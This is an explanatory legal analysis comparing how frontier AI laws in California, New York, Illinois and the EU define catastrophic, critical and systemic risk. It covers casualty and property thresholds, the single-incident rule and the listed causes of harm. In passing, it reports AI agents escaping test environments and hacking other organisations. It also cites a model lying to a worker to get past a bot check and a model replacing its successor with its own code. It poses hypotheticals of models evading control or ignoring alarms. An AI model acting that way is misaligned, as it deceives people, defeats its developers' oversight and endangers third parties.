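# How frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk, critical harm and systemic risk

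## The laws compared and the terms they define

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By December 2026 three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted one, and the European Union regulates the same kind of model through part of its AI Act. Each law defines a term for the danger it addresses. The state laws use "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a risk of mass casualties or very large property losses from a single incident. The AI Act uses "systemic risk", a broader term that also covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society. New York's law at first used "critical harm", but in March 2026, before that term took effect, the state replaced it with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Many summaries still describe the old text.

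The definitions matter because other provisions depend on them. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", defined as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of their models. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Cities and counties may not make their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

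A danger outside the definition triggers none of these duties, however serious it is. Suppose thousands of employers use a model to rank job applicants, and it consistently places applicants of one ethnic group below the rest. SB 53 would not require the developer to assess or publish anything, because nobody dies and no property is lost, although anti-discrimination law may still apply. Under the AI Act, the same pattern could count as a systemic risk if its scale were large enough. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address.

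How much a definition matters also depends on the duty attached to it. The New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the definition of critical harm would have helped determine which models a company could release. None of the three state laws now contains such a ban, and their definitions mainly determine what developers must examine and disclose. However, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so their promises about catastrophic risk are binding.

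### The state laws

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Developers report to the California Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the act covers. The act schedules no such review for the definition of "catastrophic risk".

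New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it the following year, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Section 2 of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the whole article that contained "critical harm" and inserts a new one with "catastrophic risk", defined in almost the same words as in California. Section 3 moves the start of the original act from the ninetieth day after signing to 1 January 2027, and section 5 gives the new article the same start date, so the new text replaces the old one on the day the old one would have begun to apply.

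Besides renaming the risk, the rewrite removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, and it lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules.

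Secondary accounts of the New York law need checking against the bills. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden issued after Illinois acted in July, still gave New York a 100-person casualty threshold and a test of $100 million in computing costs, both from the repealed text. Cooley describes the amended law correctly but says the original act required an annual outside audit. That requirement does not appear in S. 6953-B, the version that the amending bill identifies as the 2025 law.

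Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on the same core template, and the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk does match California's. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a report with each new model. The duties to publish a frontier AI framework and to undergo an annual independent audit start on 1 January 2028. Neither of the other states requires such an audit.

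During 2027, Illinois will require the report on a new model to summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but it will not yet require a framework. In practice, a large developer can rely on the one it already publishes for California.

Federal law could still displace the state laws. Cooley noted in the spring of 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and that the California and New York laws would remain in effect until Congress or the courts acted. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

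### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is much broader than any of the state acts. It prohibits some uses of AI and regulates many ordinary products, and only one part of it concerns general-purpose models. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its provisions apply in stages, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for testing, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

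The act states the duties on systemic risk only in general terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets them out in detail. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does.

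"Systemic risk" is easy to confuse with "high-risk", the act's label for AI systems in certain sensitive uses and products. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission still began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

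The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation under those rules. In October 2026 it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open proceedings that month or in January.

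### Which models and developers the laws cover

All four laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a first sign of how dangerous it might be. The state laws define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that substantially retrains an existing model could exceed the threshold even if the original training did not.

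The EU's figure is ten times lower and works as a presumption. A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and so to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, under recital 112 of the act as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office can release a provider from the extra duties. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside all three state laws.

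The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk using criteria in an annex to the act, so a model below the computing figure can still qualify in Europe. The state laws give no agency a comparable power over individual models. *Article 52* of the act allows a provider with new and detailed reasons to request a reassessment at least six months after a designation, and requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

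The state laws then divide developers by size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, but it places heavier duties on large frontier developers. Summaries sometimes wrongly describe it as covering only the large ones.

A smaller frontier developer in California must publish a basic report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff for raising concerns that the act protects. Only a large developer has to publish a framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk or report on its internal use of models. The act's civil penalties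 also apply only to large developers, though employees of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation. New York and Illinois use the same two tiers. New York's original RAISE Act set its threshold by spending on computing instead of revenue, and also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output.

The laws also differ in territorial scope. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited universities there. SB 53 has no express territorial limit. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

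The state definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it can cover a model that is never released to the public. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers disagree about how far that exclusion extends, and the dispute is directly relevant to the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic because the hacks happened during testing.

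### The terms in plain words

Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

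New York's original act used the term "critical harm", which has since been repealed. It meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled through a CBRN weapon or autonomous criminal conduct. Because the term referred to the harm itself, the original act used the phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm" where the current act uses "catastrophic risk".

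Systemic risk is a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and could spread widely. Signatories of the code's Safety and Security chapter must always assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model acting outside the control of its developer or user).

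Two similar terms cover events that have already happened. A "critical safety incident" under the state laws includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a single death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The EU's term is "serious incident", which can be one death or a serious breach of fundamental-rights law.

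| Term | Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Catastrophic risk | Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Critical harm | New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Repealed March 2026, before taking effect |
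| Systemic risk | EU AI Act, with the voluntary Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

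## How much harm counts

### The two limits

The state definition of catastrophic risk has two thresholds, worded in SB 53 as "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured and "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property. The first therefore requires at least 51 casualties, and a loss of exactly $1 billion does not meet the second.

New York's repealed definition of critical harm, as published by the New York State Senate, set the threshold at 100 casualties or "at least" $1 billion. The new definition lowered the casualty threshold to 51 and changed the wording to "more than" $1 billion, which makes no practical difference to the dollar threshold.

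The casualty limit counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies. On the natural reading, so are 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries. Summaries often wrongly shorten the limit to "fifty deaths", and even official documents make this error. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), uses "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage" in its synopsis and gives the full definition on the next page. Johnson's article for the news site CalMatters, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, instead makes the limit too low. It gives the limit as the death or injury of "50 or more people", which drops the word "serious" and lowers the number by one.

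None of the three acts defines "serious injury". California's Penal Code defines "serious bodily injury" to include concussion and broken bones, but SB 53 does not refer to that definition. A chemical release that put 60 people in hospital for one night might or might not meet the threshold.

The two limits are alternatives, and nothing in the acts allows a developer or regulator to combine them. An event with 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage would meet neither.

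### Where the figures came from

The figures come from SB 1047, an earlier California bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2024, set a threshold of $500 million for damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and from a model's autonomous criminal conduct. For weapons, it used the phrase "mass casualties". By August 2024, the cyberattack test had become mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Fortune (2024) reported the same sum when the bill passed the State Assembly. Neither account gives a number for mass casualties.

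Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He does not discuss the damage figure in the passages that the Assembly committee quotes from the message.

SB 53 doubled the dollar limit and replaced "mass casualties" with a number. The July 2025 draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The committee's analysis of that draft, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives one reason for the high limits, which is that the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". That reason supports a large number, but it fits 50 or 500 as well as 100. The analysis also cites advice from the governor's expert working group to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search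 engines already pose. This advice concerns the kind of danger and doesn't imply a particular casualty count.

By 5 September 2025 the casualty threshold had been halved to 50. The committee's September analysis repeats much of the July discussion with the new figure, but it omits the sentence about dire situations and gives no reason for the change. It lists amendments that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, including "narrowing and refining various definitions". Another analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, describes the changes to the definitions in the same general terms. That description does not fit the lower threshold, which widened the definition. Other September amendments did narrow the definition, and the lower threshold may have been part of a compromise, but the committee's discussion of the definition does not mention one.

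New York and Illinois then copied California's figures. The New York amendments became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026).

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial limit | Treatment of linked events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Counts a series of cyberattacks |
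| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |
| New York's original RAISE Act (repealed) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
| Amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |
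| EU AI Act | No number | No number | No single-incident rule |

None of the state acts adjusts the $1 billion limit for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today, so the limit will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms. New York and Illinois, unlike California, have a regular occasion to reconsider the limit. Under the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), the office that administers New York's act must report every year from January 2028 and may recommend changes to it. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency a similar task from January 2029.

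### Whether the two limits are of similar size

One way to compare the limits is to put a monetary value on the casualties. American agencies routinely do this with the "value of a statistical life", an estimate of what people would collectively pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million. At that value, 51 deaths amount to about $699 million, or 70 percent of the dollar limit, and 73 deaths amount to just over $1 billion.

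By this measure, the two limits are of the same order of magnitude. The earlier figure of 100 people comes to roughly $1.37 billion, which is about as close but in the other direction. The committee's discussions of the definition contain no such calculation, so the rough match may be a coincidence.

The two limits no longer match if the victims survive. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a life, or about $1.4 million, so 51 such injuries come to about $73 million, less than a tenth of the property limit. The state laws therefore treat bodily harm as catastrophic at a much lower monetary value than property loss, at least when most victims survive. This choice is defensible because property is easier to replace or insure, but a reader who sees only "50 deaths or $1 billion" would miss it.

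### What counts as property

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property". Tangible property includes buildings, power stations and computers. Intangible property has no physical form and would ordinarily include bank balances, cryptocurrency, patents and trade secrets. A theft carried out entirely on computers can therefore meet the dollar threshold.

The act expressly excludes only one kind of loss, a fall in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of a company's equipment and its market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists this exclusion among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Without it, a fall in share prices after bad news about a model could arguably have met the limit on its own. The exclusion probably does not cover the theft of shares, because it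 concerns their value.

New York and Illinois adopted both the definition and the exclusion. New York's original act had neither. It counted "damages to rights in money or property", a phrase that also appeared in California's July 2025 draft. California's final text replaced the phrase with "damage to, or loss of, property", although one passage of the September analysis still uses the old wording. The old phrase expressly named money, and it could more easily have covered a contractual right to payment. It did not settle whether a fall in share prices counted. A shareholder whose stock falls still owns the same shares with the same rights, so a court might have excluded the loss anyway.

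It is harder to say whether business lost during an outage counts, and this can be most of the cost of a large cyber incident. A cyberattack in late August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion, and attributed most of it to lost production at the company and its suppliers. If a frontier model had carried out the same attack without meaningful human oversight, the harm would have been more than twice the $1 billion limit with lost production included, but might well have been below it if only damaged systems, stolen data and the cost of repairs counted.

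The text of SB 53 can support both answers. A company does not yet own the profit on cars it has not built, so the ordinary meaning of "loss of property" seems to leave that profit out. California courts also distinguish lost income from damaged property in other settings. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak sue in negligence for lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. But the act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The equity exclusion also points towards a broad reading, because lawmakers would hardly have needed to exclude falls in share value if "property" covered only stolen or broken things.

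The narrower reading seems more likely for lost future sales, but the act does not settle the point. Some attacks would pass the limit on either reading. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, permanently scrambled data on computers around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. That total includes lost business, but the destroyed data and disabled machines were property in the ordinary sense.

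### The single-incident rule

Under all three state laws, the casualties or losses must arise from "a single incident". If a model acting without human oversight steals $1.2 billion from one bank in one operation, the loss exceeds the limit. Models that defraud 100,000 people of $12,000 each take the same amount in total, but if each fraud is its own incident, none comes close to the limit and the risk is not catastrophic. The same rule prevents separate deaths, such as those that families have linked to chatbots, from being added together to reach 51.

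New York's original act did not require casualties to come from a single incident, so 100 casualties in unconnected events could arguably have qualified together. The amendment lowered the threshold to 51 people but required that they be harmed in a single incident, which made the law narrower for harm that accumulates slowly.

The acts do not define "incident", and many real cases would fall between a clear single incident and a clear set of separate ones. If a model broke into one bank's systems and took $12,000 from each of 100,000 accounts overnight, most people would call it one incident with 100,000 victims. NotPetya, which reached thousands of organisations from one release of malware, also looks like one incident. Frauds by 100,000 unconnected people who each use the same model are plainly not one incident. A harder case is an automated campaign in which one model follows one plan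 and deceives victims one after another for six months.

The drafting history suggests that such a campaign would not count. California's July 2025 draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a six-month campaign is a good example of a scheme. Lawmakers deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct" before passing the bill, and courts usually assume that such a deletion was meant to change the law's meaning. SB 1047 had also covered a series of cyberattacks. The argument for counting the campaign again relies on the instruction to interpret the act liberally. A developer could add that one uninterrupted run of one model is a single event however many people it harms, but would rarely have a reason to argue for the wider reading.

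SB 53 has no clause that groups losses from linked events, which makes it harder to treat those events as one. The insurance dispute over the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center shows how much such wording can matter. The leaseholder's policies paid up to a limit for each "occurrence", and the leaseholder and its insurers disagreed about whether two aircraft made one occurrence or two. A federal appeals court found one under a form that grouped losses from "one series of similar causes". A jury later found two under policies that did not define "occurrence".

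### The EU's test without a number

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have a "significant impact" on the EU market, but the act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of loss. The act's computing threshold and a criterion of 10,000 registered business users, which the Assembly committee's analyses mention, help identify the models the rules cover, but do not set how much harm makes a risk systemic.

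This gives the EU flexibility that the state laws lack. The 100,000 small frauds could be a systemic risk, because together they could have a significant impact and the definition doesn't require a single incident. The definition also sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so a provider cannot avoid assessing a risk just by arguing that the likely harm is 45 deaths or $900 million in losses. It can even include harms that are hard to put a dollar value on, such as damage to an election.

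Without a fixed number, a provider cannot know in advance exactly how much harm counts. Two companies could examine the same evidence about the same kind of fraud and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, and the Commission could disagree with both. A fixed number gives companies, regulators and courts the same starting point, and makes it easier to show that a company ignored a risk it should have assessed.

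The figures in the state laws are precise, but it is less certain when a risk meets them, because developers apply them to events that have not happened and the acts give no probability at which a risk becomes "material". The exact casualty threshold hardly matters for biological weapons, since a model that could help cause a pandemic could contribute to far more than 51 deaths. The figures matter more for cyberattacks and theft, where plausible losses fall on both sides of $1 billion and counting lost business can decide whether the threshold is met. Some developers have also set their own severity thresholds in their frameworks, and these do not always match the statutory figures.

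## Which causes of harm count in the American laws

Under the three state laws, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and arises from an incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a hospital network's model miscalculated drug doses one night and 80 patients died, the deaths would exceed the casualty threshold, but the risk would not count as catastrophic because the error matches none of these causes.

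SB 53 requires both a listed cause and a harm above the threshold, but summaries sometimes omit this requirement. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents the harm threshold and the three causes as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, a model with a foreseeable chance of escaping a test environment would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could not harm anyone.

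### The three listed causes

The weapons provision in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, covers "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The act does not define "expert-level". The phrase most naturally means help that a specialist could give, such as working out why a chemical synthesis keeps failing, rather than facts from a general chemistry course. It describes the quality of the help, so it does not matter whether the person asking is a beginner or a trained chemist.

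The provision applies to release as well as creation, so it also covers advice on dispersing an agent that the attackers already have. It less clearly covers help with stealing a finished weapon from a depot. It does not cover conventional explosives, even if a bomb built with a model's help could kill 200 people.

The second provision, on autonomous conduct, covers a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct must be either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means tricking owners into handing over their property.

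None of the three acts defines "cyberattack". The test of whether conduct would be a crime if a human committed it applies only to the four named crimes, so a cyberattack can apparently count even where no criminal law forbids it.

The comparison with a human is hard to apply to murder, which requires a mental state that California law calls malice. The acts do not explain how to find such a mental state in software. A court could infer it from what the model did, as courts often do with human defendants, or from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A court could also ignore the mental state, but then every fatal accident that a model caused would look like murder, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

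The names of the crimes also mean different things in different states. In California's Penal Code, assault is an attempt to injure someone violently. In New York, it means causing an injury, and recklessness can be enough. In Illinois, it means making someone reasonably fear an attack. Causing the injury is a separate crime called battery, which the Illinois act does not list. A court would probably avoid the odd result of covering assault but not battery by giving "assault" its everyday meaning, since the act's definition does not cite the state's criminal code.

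The third provision covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If a model copied itself to outside servers and disabled a regional power grid while looking for more computing capacity, the harm would have a listed cause even if the outage was a side effect.

"Evading" is also undefined. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished evasion from malfunction. Its example of a malfunction was a system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. In one of its examples of evading oversight, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with impaired vision so that the worker would solve a test designed to block bots. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version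 was supposed to go. If courts follow this distinction, a model that carries out a badly written instruction has malfunctioned, while one that keeps going after its user tells it to stop has probably evaded control.

Two common ways for a developer to lose control of a model probably fall outside the provision. When a user "jailbreaks" a model by tricking it into ignoring its safety training, the user gets around the developer's controls, but the model is still obeying the user. If that counted as evasion, the provision would cover most deliberate misuse, and the human oversight condition in the provision on autonomous conduct would have little effect. When thieves steal a model's weights, the model has not evaded anyone. The definition of a critical safety incident lists unauthorised access to weights separately from loss of control, which suggests that lawmakers saw them as different events.

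### What New York's rewrite removed and added

New York's repealed definition of critical harm covered only harm caused by the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or by a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would, if done by a human, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, described its targets as "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction" in a document on the New York State Senate website.

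California and New York each narrowed their text in 2025, before New York adopted California's definition in 2026.

| Text | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Other crimes | Wording on the human role | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Expert-level help with creation or release | Conducting or assisting one | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | "Limited human intervention" (for crimes only) | Listed |
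| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Expert-level help with creation or release | Only without meaningful oversight | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Listed |
| RAISE Act, earlier print | Creation or use | Only as a crime | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding one | "Limited human intervention" | Not listed |
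| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 (repealed) | Creation or use | Only as a crime | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding one | "No meaningful human intervention" | Not listed |

Some comparisons misstate the wording on the human role. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) gives the New York test as "limited human intervention", a phrase from the earlier print that lawmakers replaced before they passed the bill.

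The rewrite removed most crimes from the list. Suppose a model runs a battery storage site unsupervised and ignores repeated fire alarms to keep output high, and the fire destroys $1.3 billion of equipment. Recklessly damaging someone else's property is a crime in New York, so this could have been critical harm under the original act. Under the current text, the model has not attacked a computer, killed or assaulted anyone, or taken property, and it has not evaded control because nobody tried to stop it. The original act would also have covered manslaughter, which in New York includes recklessly causing a death. The new text lists murder but not manslaughter, and murder in New York normally requires intent or an extreme indifference to human life.

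The old text also covered a model that solicited a crime or aided and abetted one. Without those words, the definition less clearly covers a model that persuades people to commit arson, although prosecutors can sometimes treat a person who arranges a killing as guilty of murder.

Another deletion widened the definition by removing a limit on harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who used the model. In the New York State Senate's text of the original act, such harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have reasonably prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

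These conditions were hard to meet. A company might foresee that someone could use its chatbot to make a nerve agent, but few would call that a probable consequence of releasing the chatbot. More strangely, the condition on prevention would have excluded harm from misuse that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had required only that the developer's activities make it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. California's definition contains no such clause, and New York dropped its clause when it adopted California's definition.

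New York's amendment added cyberattacks and loss of control to the named causes of harm. Adding cyberattacks changed the law less than adding loss of control, because breaking into or damaging computers was already a crime in New York and so was already covered. The original act required developers to test whether a model could evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, but the resulting harm counted only if the escape led to a weapon or a crime. The new article, in the New York State Senate's text of the amending bill, counts harm from loss of control without that condition.

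Illinois uses the same list as California and New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds "fraud" to it in a summary written before the governor signed the bill, but the signed act lists "theft by false pretense", not fraud. Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, correctly leaves fraud out.

For most scams, the difference between fraud and theft by false pretense does not matter, because a model that poses as a bank and persuades customers to transfer their savings commits theft by false pretense. It does matter for frauds in which no victim hands anything over. For example, a model might forge inspection records for a bridge that later collapses, causing $1.2 billion in damage. That would be fraud in the ordinary sense, but the provision would not apply because the model would not have obtained any property by deception.

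### Helping an attacker and acting alone

The weapons provision applies when a model helps a human attacker, while the provision on autonomous conduct applies only when the model acts largely alone. The law can therefore treat two attacks differently even when the same people use the same model to do the same amount of harm.

Suppose a criminal gang asks a frontier model how to make a nerve agent. The model corrects the gang's mistakes, suggests substitutes for chemicals the gang cannot buy and explains how to spread the agent through a ventilation system. The gang releases the agent in an office building and seriously injures 60 people. This fits the weapons provision even though gang members made every decision and did all the physical work, because the provision contains no condition about human oversight.

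Now suppose that the gang uses the model to write malware instead. The gang breaks into the networks of a group of hospitals with a stolen password and installs the malware. Emergency departments lose their records and monitoring systems, and 60 patients are seriously injured because treatment comes too late. On the most natural reading, this second attack has none of the listed causes. The malware is not a CBRN weapon. The gang carried out the cyberattack, and the model's own conduct was limited to writing code on request. Even if writing the code counts as part of the attack, humans directed and supervised that work. The model also did what its user wanted, so it did not evade that user's control.

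California's July 2025 draft would have covered both attacks. It defined a "dangerous capability" to include the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement, according to an analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, lawmakers had removed "or assist in" and made cyberattacks subject to the oversight condition.

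The committee's explanation of the final text does not mention that consequence. Its September analysis justifies including cyberattacks partly on the ground that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, which once took a skilled computer scientist. That concern applies to attackers who use a model as an assistant, but the definition leaves most of them out. The analysis also cites models that find vulnerabilities on their own, and that reason does fit the definition.

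There is a reasonable case for treating cyberattacks differently from nerve agent attacks. Programmers routinely use models to write and test code, and much of what helps an attacker also helps a defender. A definition that covered any assistance with a cyberattack could require companies to assess a large share of ordinary coding help. Expert help with nerve agents has far fewer legitimate users. Even so, the casualty and dollar thresholds would have screened out minor attacks, and the July draft could have limited its cyber provision to expert-level help, as it did for weapons.

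Under New York's original act, the results might have been reversed. The threshold was 100 people, so assume that each attack seriously injures 120. The nerve agent fell within the weapons cause, but the developer could have argued that the gang's crime was not a probable consequence of releasing the model. The malware had a possible route through the words on aiding and abetting, since a person who knowingly wrote the code for the gang would be an accomplice. The developer would have replied that the gang's requests were meaningful human intervention. The state could have answered that an accomplice always has somebody to help, so the words on aiding would be nearly useless if the other person's involvement defeated them. (The clause on intervening human actors would have been an obstacle here too.)

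### When human oversight is "meaningful"

Few real attacks would be as simple as the malware example. AI agents can now do much of the work of a cyberattack while people choose the target, approve certain steps or check on progress, as they did in a 2025 espionage campaign. Whether such an attack counts depends on the meaning of "meaningful", which the acts do not define.

No court appears to have interpreted the definition of catastrophic risk, which so far applies only in California. Two recent lawsuits could lead a court to do so, but only if a claim depends on the definition, such as a claim that a company misled the public about catastrophic risk. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Three days later, California's attorney general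 sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Suppose the gang tells an agent to disable every hospital in a city until the hospitals pay a ransom. The agent finds weaknesses in their networks, writes the malware and spreads it over four days. A member of the gang reads a progress report each evening and raises the ransom on the third day.

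One approach would be to judge whether human involvement was meaningful by who did the work. The agent did almost all of it, so the gang's involvement would not be meaningful. The committee's September analysis gives this approach some support, because it describes the danger as models that operate with "minimal or no human prompting". If the law is meant to cover models that operate with minimal prompting, a few short messages should not exclude the agent.

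Another approach is to ask who controlled the outcome. The gang chose the targets, received regular reports and could have called off the attack, so its supervision was meaningful however little time it took. The drafting history supports this approach. Lawmakers replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and an attack with a few important human decisions fits the old phrase much better than the new one.

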